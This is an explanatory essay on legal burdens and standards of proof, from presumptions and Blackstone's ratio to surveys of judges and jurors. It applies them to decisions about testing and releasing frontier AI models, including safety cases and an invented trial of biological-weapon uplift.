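# Legal standards of proof as models for AI safety determinations

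## What is a burden of proof, and what would it decide about an AI system?

A burden of proof is a legal duty to establish a disputed fact. Courts and government agencies have to reach decisions even when the evidence is inconclusive, so they need rules for which side must prove a claim, how certain the judge or jury must be before accepting it, and who loses if the evidence falls short.

The same problem comes up with artificial intelligence. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. If the results are unclear, somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and that person will follow some rule for handling doubt, even if it is unwritten.

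### Two duties under one name

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for the decision-maker to consider it at all. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the decision-maker is not convinced.

The judge, not the jury, decides whether a party has met the burden of production, according to the evidence textbook section *Burden of Production*. A party meets it if a reasonable jury could find for that party on the evidence so far. Otherwise, the judge takes the issue away from the jury, usually by directing a verdict against that party. *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* (Benson, 2008) gives the example of a wrongful-death suit in which the defendant disputes the cause of death. If the plaintiff offers too little evidence of the cause, the judge directs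 a verdict for the defendant. If the plaintiff's evidence is so strong that no reasonable jury could reject it, the burden of production moves to the defendant, who must answer that evidence or have the judge decide the point for the plaintiff. This burden can shift several times during a trial. The burden of persuasion generally stays with the party that had it at the start, and it matters only at the end, when the jury weighs all the evidence.

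The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court considered two such ties in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). In one, Andrew Ondecko, who had mined coal for 31 years, claimed disability benefits for black lung disease, and the medical evidence on each side was equally convincing. He won benefits under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, which decided ties in the worker's favor. The Court struck the rule down. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs hearings at federal agencies, puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise, and the majority read "burden of proof" there as the burden of persuasion. A worker who asks for benefits is the proponent, and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

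Under that default, a company applying for a licence to release a model would probably bear the burden of proof as the proponent of the licence, while an agency seeking to order a model off the market would probably bear it as the proponent of the order. A legislature that chooses between licensing and stop orders may therefore decide who bears the burden without ever debating it.

### Presumptions

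A presumption is a rule that proof of one fact counts as proof of another until someone rebuts it. In the standard example, once a sender proves that she addressed and mailed a letter correctly, the court treats it as received, even if nobody saw it arrive.

Legislatures and courts create presumptions for different reasons, which Méndez's *Presumptions and Burden of Proof* (2003) describes for California. Often the presumed fact is very likely, as with the letter. Sometimes the other side has much easier access to any evidence against it. Sometimes the reason is policy. California presumes that a person whom nobody has heard from in five years is dead, even where ordinary life expectancy suggests otherwise, because heirs need to settle the estate.

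Scholars have disagreed about what happens to a presumption when the other side brings contrary evidence. Suppose the addressee testifies that the letter never came. James Thayer, a Harvard law professor writing in the 1890s, thought that a presumption shifts only the burden of production. The addressee's testimony meets that burden, so the presumption vanishes and the sender must persuade the jury without it. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. Edmund Morgan, also at Harvard and writing about half a century later, thought this gave presumptions too little weight, because a flimsy denial shouldn't be enough to destroy a presumption that was created for a good reason. On his view the burden of persuasion shifts as well, so the addressee has to convince the jury that the letter didn't arrive.

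Congress had to choose between Thayer's and Morgan's views of presumptions when it enacted the federal *Rules of Evidence* in 1975. The drafting committee wrote Morgan's view into Rule 301. The House of Representatives preferred a compromise in which the jury would weigh the presumption as evidence, but a Senate committee objected that presumptions are "ways of dealing with evidence" and can't be weighed like testimony. Under the Senate's version, which became law, the party facing a presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it originally. Most commentators read this as Thayer's view.

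The Sixth Circuit's *In re the Yoder Company* (1985) shows how the difference can decide a case. Mark Bratton was suing the Yoder Company over the loss of four fingers when it filed for bankruptcy. He filed his claim with the bankruptcy court about eight months after the deadline, and his lawyer testified that he had never received notice of the deadline. The bankruptcy court presumed that the notice had arrived because someone had mailed the notices, and it continued to treat the presumption as evidence after the lawyer's denial. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. It held that the presumption had no force as evidence once the lawyer had testified. There was little other evidence, and nobody had kept a copy of the 1,442 address labels. The court acknowledged that a common-sense inference can remain after a presumption is gone, so a jury may still reason that mailed letters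 usually arrive, but a judge will not instruct it that it must.

California kept both kinds of presumption. In Méndez's example of the Morgan kind, a driver breaks a speed limit and hits someone. The court presumes the driver was careless, and he must then persuade the jury that speeding was reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose an AI statute required developers to prove their models safe, but presumed safety for any model that passed a fixed set of tests. An outside researcher then reports that she got a model to do something dangerous that the tests had missed. Under Thayer's view, a credible report would end the presumption, and the developer would again have to prove safety with all the evidence it had. Under Morgan's view, the model would keep its presumption unless the objectors could persuade the decision-maker that it was dangerous. Thayer's view seems the better fit for this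 presumption, because one solid counterexample is a good reason to stop relying on a test. It would also be the likely default in a federal civil case if the statute were silent, though the textbook section *Federal Rule 301* points out that Congress can adopt a Morgan presumption.

### How certain, how careful, how closely

A standard of proof is how certain the decision-maker must be before treating a claim as proved. American law has five main ones, from the weakest up:

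- Reasonable suspicion: specific facts that amount to more than a hunch. A police officer needs this much to stop someone briefly.
- Probable cause: a fair basis for believing that someone has committed a crime or that a search will turn up evidence. Police need it for an arrest or a search warrant.
- Preponderance of the evidence: more likely than not. This is the ordinary civil standard.
- Clear and convincing evidence: a firmer level of belief, which courts use in a limited set of civil cases.
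- Beyond reasonable doubt: the criminal standard, and the strictest in general use.

Courts rarely put a number on any standard of proof except preponderance of the evidence. The two lowest standards, reasonable suspicion and probable cause, mostly permit a further step, such as a search. Courts decide cases using the other three, which are preponderance, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. AI regulation could make the same distinction, so that weak evidence of danger would be enough to order more tests but not to ban a model.

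The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor claimed that its sales representatives fell outside the overtime law. Everyone agreed that the employer had to prove this but disagreed about the standard, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously chose preponderance of the evidence over clear and convincing evidence. The Court explained that preponderance is the default in civil cases and that courts depart from it in three situations: when a statute sets a higher standard, when the Constitution requires one (as it does before a state may commit someone to a mental hospital), and in rare cases when the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual, such as stripping a person of citizenship. Ordering a company to withhold a product seems much more conventional than that. If Congress let an agency go to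 court to block a model without specifying a standard, the agency would probably have to show only that its claim was more likely true than not.

A standard of conduct sets how carefully someone must act, while a standard of proof sets how sure a jury must be that the person failed to act that way. The speeding driver's duty to take reasonable care toward other people on the road was a standard of conduct. A law that told AI developers to take reasonable care against catastrophe would also set a standard of conduct, and would leave the standard of proof to the civil default.

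A standard of review is how closely a court examines a decision that an agency or a lower court has already made. In Bratton's case, the appeals judges could only overturn the finding that the notice had arrived if that finding was "clearly erroneous", and they held that it was. They would have had to uphold the finding if it had been merely doubtful. A court that upholds an agency's finding about an AI model under this kind of standard hasn't itself decided whether the model is safe or dangerous.

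### What there is to decide about an AI system

At least five decisions about AI need a rule for doubt:

1. Has a model crossed a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards?
2. May the developer continue training it?
3. May the developer release it?
4. May a government stop the training or the release?
5. If the model causes harm, is the developer liable?

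The first is a question of fact, and its answer helps decide the others. The middle three require the decision-maker to predict what the model will do. Only the last concerns something that has already happened, as an ordinary lawsuit does, and there the injured person would normally have to prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence.

For forward-looking decisions, older industries such as nuclear power and aviation use a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, propose extending the practice to AI. The developer states an objective, argues that the system meets it, supports the argument with evidence, and specifies the conditions in which the argument holds. In their example, the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000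 or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. They offer this as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless the developer's argument convinces the reviewer. In legal terms, the developer bears both burdens. But the standard of proof is still missing, because the one-in-ten-million target specifies how safe the model must be, not how sure the reviewer must be that it is that safe. A reviewer could accept slight evidence that a model meets a strict target, or demand near-certainty that it meets a lax one.

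The effect of a burden of proof also depends on who reviews the evidence. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to go to regulators in some settings and to the developer's own board in others. In court, the party with the burden of persuasion never decides whether it has met that burden. When a board reviews its own company's safety case, the company is making that decision for itself, so the burden constrains it much less. Critics also object more broadly that a polished safety case can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work.

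### One inconclusive evaluation

A decision-maker can err by treating a dangerous system as safe (a wrongful clearance) or a safe system as dangerous (a false alarm). No rule avoids both errors when the evidence is poor.

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know whether its new model substantially helps novices with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. It recruits forty volunteers and gives them a harmless task that needs the same skills. Twenty use the model, and nine of them succeed. The other twenty use only a search engine, and six succeed. The difference of three people could easily be luck, but it could also be a real effect that the trial was too small to show clearly. The reviewers consider all the evidence and conclude that it is evenly balanced.

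When the evidence proves neither danger nor safety, the burden of proof decides whether the developer can release the model, even if both sides agree on the facts. If the regulator must prove danger, the developer releases the model. This is a wrongful clearance if the model turns out to be dangerous. If the developer must prove safety, the release has to wait, which is a false alarm if the model turns out to be harmless.

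Other states of the evidence give different results, and the standard of proof begins to matter as well:

| What the evidence shows | Regulator must prove danger, by a preponderance | Developer must prove safety, by a preponderance | Developer must prove safety, by clear and convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger more likely | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Evenly balanced | Release | Delay | Delay |
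| Safety somewhat more likely | Release | Release | Delay |
| Safety very likely | Release | Release | Release |

Moving the burden from regulator to developer changes only the second row. Exact ties should be rare, but a reviewer who can't tell which side is stronger is in the same position as one who sees a tie, and that could happen often with new models and small trials. Raising the standard changes the third row too, and can make release easier or harder. If the regulator had to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence, the developer could release some models that were more likely dangerous than safe.

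The burden of production can decide a case before anyone weighs the evidence. If the regulator bears it and has no test results, perhaps because the developer never ran any tests, the developer releases the model without anyone having examined whether it is safe.

The burden of proof also affects who has a reason to run a larger trial, where four hundred volunteers might settle a question that forty could not. If the regulator must prove danger, the developer can already release the model and has little reason to pay for the larger trial, while the regulator needs the trial but may not have access to the model. If the developer must prove safety, it has both the model and a reason to run the trial.

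## How do the costs of error set the threshold?

Raising a standard of proof reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so whoever sets the standard has to decide which error is worse, and by how much. The best-known answer is Blackstone's ratio, named after the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer".

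*n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997), a half-joking survey, collects the numbers other writers chose. Chief Justice John Fortescue said twenty in 1471, the English judge Matthew Hale said five in the seventeenth century, Benjamin Franklin said a hundred, and Maimonides, the medieval Jewish legal scholar, said a thousand. American state courts have also disagreed, and Volokh found opinions endorsing a ratio of one in Florida, ten in Michigan, 99 in New Mexico and 100 in Oklahoma. Otto von Bismarck supposedly reversed the maxim, preferring that ten innocent people suffer than that one guilty person escape.

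Hardly anyone treats these numbers as targets. Johnson (2016), in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, says that nobody wants courts to acquit exactly ten guilty defendants for each innocent one they convict, and that lawyers recite the maxim to express a general preference for false acquittals over false convictions. It is unclear how far the public still shares that preference. Calder (2013), in *Blackstone's warning*, reported that his students hesitated when he introduced the maxim, and he linked this to their growing up after the Columbine shootings and the September 11 attacks. One teacher's impression of his own classes is weak evidence about the wider public.

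James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian critic of the maxim, objected that "everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing". Acquitting ten shoplifters does much less damage than acquitting ten murderers, so a single number can't be right for both. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had already suggested a better approach, in which a court compares the harm from each kind of error by asking whether citizens have more to fear from mistaken convictions or from the crimes that would follow mistaken acquittals.

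### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a decision-maker must either act on a claim or not. In a criminal trial the claim is that the defendant is guilty, and acting means convicting. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, C1 the cost of acting when it is false, and C2 the cost of failing to act when it is true.

If she acts, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If she doesn't act, she is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C2. Acting is better when

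p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1,

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful conviction costs ten times as much as a wrongful acquittal, it is 10/11, or about 0.91. The historical ratios give these thresholds if we read them as ratios of costs:

| Cost of convicting an innocent person, relative to acquitting a guilty one | Convict when the probability of guilt exceeds |
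|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times (Hale) | 83% |
| 10 times (Blackstone) | 91% |
| 20 times (Fortescue) | 95% |
| 100 times (Franklin) | 99% |
| 1,000 times (Maimonides) | 99.9% |

John Kaplan, an American law professor, applied this reasoning to trials in a 1968 article on decision theory, noting that the preponderance standard makes sense if both errors are equally costly. Justice John Harlan cited Kaplan two years later in *In re Winship*, where the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction. Harlan wrote that the standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) observe that judges who refuse to define reasonable doubt are willing to quote a numerical ratio of errors. An earlier version of their article, *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2018), treats those ratios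 as the judges' estimates of the errors' relative costs, which can be used to calculate a standard.

Laurence Tribe thought in 1971 that if anyone used such a model, it should be the lawmaker choosing a standard for the whole trial system, not the jury in a particular case. This seems right for AI too, because a reviewer who could reset the costs of error for each AI model could reach any decision she liked.

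Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold, so multiplying both costs by the same amount doesn't change it. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes this point in reply to the common argument that high stakes justify the criminal standard, since high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too. Someone who wants a strict standard for AI because the stakes are enormous also has to show that one error is much worse than the other.

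The formula also has to include the value of correct decisions, because the threshold depends on how much worse each error is than the correct decision in the same case. Suppose a wrongful conviction is worth −10, a wrongful acquittal −1, and both correct outcomes 0. The threshold is 91%, as before. Now suppose that convicting a guilty person is worth +4, because it prevents further crimes. Acquitting that person is then 5 units worse than convicting, instead of 1, and the threshold falls to 10/15, or 67%, even though the values of the two errors have not changed. A person who accepts Blackstone's ranking of the errors could therefore support a standard well below 91%.

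### Why a ratio of costs is not a ratio of errors

DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, not necessarily ten to one. The ratio depends on how well juries can tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and on how many defendants are guilty.

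Two hypothetical counties each try 1,000 people. Juries in both convict only when they judge guilt to be more than 91% likely. Their estimates are accurate, so 95 of every 100 defendants they judge 95% likely to be guilty are guilty.

| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants convicted | 900, each 95% likely to be guilty | 400, each 99% likely to be guilty |
| Defendants acquitted | 100, each 10% likely to be guilty | 600, each 80% likely to be guilty |
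| Innocent people convicted | 45 | 4 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 10 | 480 |
| Guilty acquitted per innocent convicted | 0.2 | 120 |

Juries in County A and County B follow the same rule, and about the same share of defendants are guilty in both places (just under nine in ten). But County A convicts more than four innocent people for every guilty person it acquits, which seems to violate Blackstone's principle, while County B acquits 120 guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, which seems far too lenient. The ratios differ because the strength of the evidence is distributed differently across cases in the two counties.

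A politician in County B might want to lower the standard to 75% to reduce the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. If a wrongful conviction costs 10 and a wrongful acquittal costs 1, the county's errors now cost 4 × 10 + 480 × 1 = 520. Under the lower standard, juries would convict the other 600 defendants as well. This would eliminate the wrongful acquittals and lower the ratio, but it would add 120 wrongful convictions and raise the total cost to 1,240. DeKay concludes that the problem is aiming for a particular ratio of errors, not using probability thresholds.

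### Kaplow's objection

The formula minimizes the harm from errors in a fixed set of cases. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, argues that this is the wrong approach for most lawsuits and prosecutions, because the standard of proof also changes what people do before they get to court. A lower standard deters more harmful acts because wrongdoers expect to lose more often, but it also discourages harmless acts that look similar, because innocent people expect to lose more often too. Kaplow calls this second effect chilling. One of his examples is a doctor who avoids risky patients for fear of a malpractice suit.

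In Kaplow's example of the trade-off, a slightly lower standard raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110, which deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act. Each act does 300 of harm, so deterring one leaves society about 195 better off after subtracting the person's lost gain. The lower standard also raises the expected penalty for a harmless act from 10 to 12. People who would have gained about 11 from a harmless act now give it up, and society loses that 11.

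Whether lowering the standard is worthwhile depends on how many people would change their behavior in response. If it deters ten harmful acts and chills a hundred harmless ones, the gain is 1,950 and the loss is 1,100, so the lower standard is better. If it chills two hundred harmless acts, the loss is 2,200 and the old standard is better. This comparison doesn't depend on whether a particular defendant is more likely than not to have done wrong, so the best standard could be far stricter or far laxer than a preponderance of the evidence. A stricter standard might lead to more wrongful convictions, because weaker deterrence means more crimes, more investigations and more innocent suspects.

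Allen and Stein (2013), in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, reply that nobody could run such a system. To set a standard for trespass, a lawmaker would need separate figures for walking across a field, parking there with a lover, dumping clean soil and dumping toxic waste. People would then change their behaviour to exploit the new standards, which would make the figures out of date. Kaplow had already argued that applying the preponderance standard properly takes just as much information, since a court would need to know how often harmful and harmless acts come before it. Allen and Stein answer that courts have never applied it that way, and that jurors decide whose story the evidence supports better.

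They also argue that the standard of proof doesn't have to weigh costs and benefits again, because the law already does so when it defines wrongdoing. Negligence, for instance, depends on whether someone took too much risk given what they knew at the time. Stein's later article *The New Doctrinalism* adds the moral objection that a trial is about whether this defendant is accountable to this accuser, and that rules of evidence should serve that purpose. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* defends existing practice on economic grounds, arguing that the common-law standard, combined with the rules of evidence, may give people the strongest possible incentive to behave well. Kaplow objects that earlier economic work usually ignored chilling.

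The practical objection is convincing for ordinary courts but much less so for a regulator deciding whether to license something, because agencies already sort products into classes and gather data on their harms and benefits. Kaplow himself treats licensing differently. He thinks the right threshold for permitting future conduct depends on how likely the conduct is to be harmful, how much harm it would do, and how much benefit a refusal would sacrifice, which is very close to the cost formula. His example is a driving test, where the examiner should be much surer of an applicant who will carry hazardous substances than of one who wants an ordinary licence.

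Decisions about releasing an AI model are mostly of this type, so the cost formula is a reasonable place to start. Deterrence and chilling matter more for liability after a model has caused harm, but they still matter in licensing. Kaplow notes that the chance of a refusal affects how much drug companies invest in research, and AI developers would presumably respond similarly.

### A release decision with invented costs

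Suppose releasing a new model would bring 1 unit of benefit, but would also do 100 units of harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. A false alarm then loses the 1 unit of benefit, while a wrongful clearance causes a net loss of 99 units, because users still get the benefit.

Suppose the claim is that a model is dangerous, and acting on it means holding the model back. If releasing a dangerous model has a cost of 99 and holding back a safe one has a cost of 1, the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. At a 2% chance of danger, releasing the model has an expected cost of 1.98 and holding it back 0.98, so it should be held back. At 0.5%, the expected cost is about 0.5 for releasing it and about 1 for holding it back, so it should be released.

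Holding a model back whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1% is the same as refusing release unless the chance of safety is at least 99%. A legislature could require the regulator to prove a danger above 1% or the developer to prove safety to 99%, and the same models would be released, apart from exact ties and cases where nobody brings any evidence. Which side bears the burden of persuasion may therefore matter less than where the threshold is set. With these costs, the preponderance standard is far too lax whichever side bears the burden. The evenly balanced evidence in the biological weapons trial would clearly justify holding the model back, since a 50% chance of danger is fifty times the threshold.

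DeKay's warning applies here too. If a hundred models each had a 2% chance of being dangerous, the regulator would hold back all of them, and about 98 would be false alarms. Each decision would still be right given the costs of error, even though critics would say the regulator was almost always wrong.

The threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. A developer that would bear only 9 of the 99 units of cost, perhaps because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest, has a threshold of 10%. It would want to release a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, even if it agreed with the regulator about all the evidence.

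### Unknown and unlimited costs

Nobody knows whether a wrongful clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the true ratio is 9, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 999, the threshold is 0.1%. A model with a 0.5% chance of danger should be released under the first ratio and held back under the second. A trial with forty volunteers couldn't distinguish between probabilities this small, so reviewers would be comparing a very rough probability with a very rough threshold. Reviewers who agreed about all the test results might still disagree about the release.

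The threshold stops being useful if someone claims that the cost of a wrongful clearance has no limit, for example because the model might cause human extinction. As C2 grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero, and with an infinite cost any chance of danger above zero is enough to hold the model back. No test can bring the chance down to exactly zero, so no model could ever be released and testing would be pointless. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, saw the same problem in criminal law. In a passage that Volokh quotes, he complained that writers had raised the number of guilty men who should go free to save one innocent man from ten to a hundred to a thousand, until some demanded absolute certainty, which would mean that nobody could ever be punished.

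Opponents can argue that the model might help prevent a catastrophe, so wrongly holding it back would also do unlimited harm. The threshold is then infinity divided by infinity, which has no definite value. To get an answer, somebody has to put finite numbers on the harm from both errors, however uncomfortable that is.

Some people have no threshold at all. DeKay, following Kaplan, describes one jury that would rather convict a defendant even if he were innocent and another that thinks the penalty too harsh even for the guilty, so the probability of guilt makes no difference to either. Better evidence about an AI model's risks would likewise not change some people's minds about releasing it. Someone who wants AI development to slow down whatever those risks are would, like the first jury, hold back even a safe model. Someone who believes that a competitor will soon release something just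 as dangerous may, like the second, see no point in holding back even a dangerous one.

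## How certain must a judge or juror be under each standard?

The cost formula gives a threshold as a percentage, but judges and jurors get only a phrase, such as "beyond a reasonable doubt". Since the late 1960s, researchers have asked them what these phrases mean in numbers.

In *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, Simon and Mahan (1971) drew on a postal survey of about 350 American judges. They also played a recorded murder trial to 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students, who deliberated in groups and then answered similar questions. To convict beyond a reasonable doubt, the average judge wanted an 89% chance of guilt and the average juror 79%. For preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard, the judges averaged 61% and the jurors 77%, so the jurors treated it as almost as strict as the criminal standard.

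Two later surveys covered only judges. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, wrote to every federal judge and got back 195 completed questionnaires. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports the answers of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who filled in a similar form at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. These are the average answers, by year of publication:

| Standard | Judges, 1971 | Federal judges, 1982 | Mostly state judges, 2016 | Jurors, 1971 |
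|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | not asked | 30% | 42% | not asked |
| Probable cause | not asked | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 61% | 55% | 54% | 77% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | not asked | 75% | 73% | not asked |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 89% | 90% | 90% | 79% |

The judges' average for reasonable doubt has barely changed in forty years and is very close to the 91% that follows from Blackstone's ratio. But individual judges and jurors differ widely. In the 1971 results, 31% of judges would convict at a probability of guilt of 80% or less, while another 31% required 100%. About one juror in six would convict at 50% or less, and more than a third required 100%.

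Some of this disagreement may arise because judges interpreted the question differently. One judge in McCauliff's survey explained that proof must be "100% beyond a reasonable doubt", which is true but doesn't specify a probability of guilt.

Judges disagreed most about the weakest standards. In the 2016 results, the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, was 7 points for reasonable doubt and more than 22 for reasonable suspicion. One federal judge told McCauliff that he had "never heard of" reasonable suspicion. If an AI law let a regulator order extra tests on reasonable suspicion of danger, different officials would probably apply it very differently.

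### Ten judges and a hijacker

Disagreement about the numbers could affect how long someone spends in prison. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein had to sentence Daniel Fatico, who had pleaded guilty in a hijacking case. The government claimed that Fatico belonged to the Gambino crime family. Weinstein expected that finding Fatico to be a member would add about five years to his time in prison, so he had to decide how certain of the membership he needed to be.

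Weinstein published the answers of ten judges in his district. They put proof beyond a reasonable doubt anywhere from 76% to 95%, and clear and convincing evidence from 60% to 75%. Two gave no figure for clear and convincing evidence: one called the standard "elusive and unhelpful", and the other wouldn't give a number. Weinstein also asked about a fourth standard, "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, which should fall between clear and convincing evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. One judge put it at 90%, above his own figure for reasonable doubt.

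Weinstein applied this fourth standard, which he put at above 80%, and found a probability of membership of "at least 80%". Two of the ten judges would have counted 80% as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The appeals court affirmed the sentence in *U.S. v. Fatico*, but it may have later ruled out his choice of standard. According to Punch and Jurists' summary of *U.S. v. Cordoba-Murgas* (2000), the same court held that judges may not demand more than a preponderance of the evidence for certain uncharged facts at sentencing.

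Weinstein estimated that the exact threshold makes a difference in no more than one criminal case in ten, because guilt is usually either clear or very doubtful. The share would probably be higher for decisions about AI models, at least while the evidence comes from tests as weak as the forty-volunteer trial.

### Different methods, different numbers

All these figures come from direct rating, in which people state their threshold. Researchers can also infer thresholds from people's decisions. In one part of Simon and Mahan's experiment, jurors estimated how likely the defendant was to have committed the crime and then gave a verdict. Those who voted guilty had given an average estimate of 68%. Nobody should vote guilty below their own threshold, so this group's thresholds must have averaged 68% or less, well under the 79% that jurors stated when asked directly. However, the group had only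 about a dozen people, and jurors with low thresholds were more likely to be in it.

The order of the questions also seemed to affect verdicts. When jurors gave a verdict first, 51% voted guilty, compared with 38% when they estimated the probability first. Among the students, the figures were 20% and 9%. Simon and Mahan had not predicted this, and suggested that having to give a number makes people more cautious. With 37 jurors in one group and 32 in the other, the difference between them could be due to chance, but the students' verdicts differed in the same direction.

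A single number may not capture how people understand "beyond reasonable doubt". Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson (2015), in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, treat the phrase like "very likely", which covers a range of probabilities. They measure how well each probability fits the phrase for a given person. In their illustration, a juror thinks 90% fits perfectly, 51% to 89% fits to some degree, and nothing else fits. Their earlier experiments found that one person's range could run from around 50% to over 90%. A juror with that range who thought guilt was 70% likely could convict or acquit without thinking she had misapplied the standard.

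Better definitions might narrow these ranges, but the evidence is mixed. Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick (1996) gave 480 adults, in six-person juries, different explanations of reasonable doubt. Dhami and colleagues report that those told to be "firmly convinced" interpreted the standard most strictly, but the average threshold across the study was only 61%. In another experiment, "firmly convinced" led to more guilty verdicts than no definition did. In a survey of jurors in *Vargas v. Keane* (1996), a federal appeal, average thresholds ranged from 79% to 94% depending on the wording, but according to the opinion, the sample was too small to settle anything.

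Numbers seem to convey a standard of proof better than words do. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton (1985) gave students mock civil cases and defined the standard either in the usual legal language or as a probability of 51%, 71% or 91%. The legal definitions made no difference to verdicts, but with the percentages, students found for the plaintiff less often as the standard rose. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a later review, reaches the same conclusion. This is good evidence that people respond to a higher number, but it doesn't prove that a juror who hears "91%" convicts only when guilt is at least 91% likely.

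### Why courts refuse to give a number

These results have not persuaded the courts. Over 90% of the judges in Simon's survey opposed deciding cases by having jurors estimate a probability for the court to apply. They said that percentages can't capture everything that bears on guilt, and that jurors already understand the standards. The second claim is hard to defend, since jurors put preponderance at 77% when it requires only more than 50%.

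Some courts won't define reasonable doubt. According to *Reasonable Doubt*, a Queensland Courts guide for trial judges, Australia's High Court has said that it is generally unwise for a judge to explain the phrase, though judges may contrast it with the civil standard. *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, a paper for an Australian judges' conference, questions this policy and notes that juries often ask what the phrase means. Wyoming also leaves it undefined. *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* cites a study of real jurors there in which nearly a third believed that once the state had produced some evidence, the defendant had to persuade them of his innocence. Misunderstanding who bears the burden of persuasion is a worse mistake than setting the threshold ten percentage points too high or too low.

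Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought that numerical probabilities help investors and scientists but are unlikely to help a jury deliberate. Kagehiro and Stanton's results are evidence against this view, although their students read cases that were simpler than real trials.

In McCauliff's summary, Laurence Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* objects that a court that announced an acceptable risk of error would be telling jurors they may convict despite a doubt they can measure, and that jurors would end up applying a weaker standard. Simon and Mahan's jurors became more cautious when they had to estimate a probability, which is weak evidence against that prediction. Tribe may still be right that a 95% standard would damage public trust because it openly accepts that some of the people in prison will be innocent, though leaving the number out would not prevent those wrongful convictions.

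The risk of false precision is a better reason for caution. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes *In re As.H.* (2004), in which a robbery victim in Washington, D.C., rated her certainty about a suspect at "seven or eight" out of ten. There was no other evidence against him. The appeals court overturned the guilty finding, partly by comparing her rating with the judges' answers in Simon and Mahan's study, an effort the dissenting judge called "a search for fool's gold". The court said that very few judges, if any, would accept 80% as proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that all of them would reject 70%. In fact, 31% of the judges in the study had put their threshold at 80% or lower, and 8% at 70% or lower. The court also treated the witness's confidence as the probability of guilt, although confident witnesses can be wrong.

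Most of these objections are weaker for AI decisions. The reviewers would be specialists who could learn to use probabilities, and their decisions would not send anyone to prison. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change offer a precedent. They use a fixed scale of phrases tied to probabilities, in which "very likely" means more than 90%. Members of the public who saw only the words took "very likely" to mean 65% to 75%. Experiments found that readers understood best when they saw the phrase and the number together.

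An AI regulator could likewise put a number on its standard of proof, although the US nuclear regulator has refused to quantify its own. A number would also show how little a developer tells us by saying it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, since that could mean a 1% chance or a 60% one.

### The standard in the middle

American courts use clear and convincing evidence when the ordinary civil standard seems too risky for one side but the criminal standard would be too hard for the other to meet. The U.S. Supreme Court developed its reasons for choosing among standards in a series of cases that began with *In re Winship*.

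Winship was a twelve-year-old accused of stealing $112 from a woman's purse. A New York family court found against him by a preponderance of the evidence, and he could have spent six years in a training school. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion required proof beyond reasonable doubt because a criminal defendant may lose his liberty and would be stigmatized by a conviction. Brennan added that the criminal law would lose its moral force if people wondered whether courts were condemning the innocent.

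In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state could commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. It thought preponderance too weak, because a wrongful commitment would hurt the person far more than a wrongful refusal would hurt the state. It also rejected the criminal standard, because psychiatrists could rarely be that sure that someone was both mentally ill and dangerous. Under that standard, a state might never be able to commit people who badly needed treatment.

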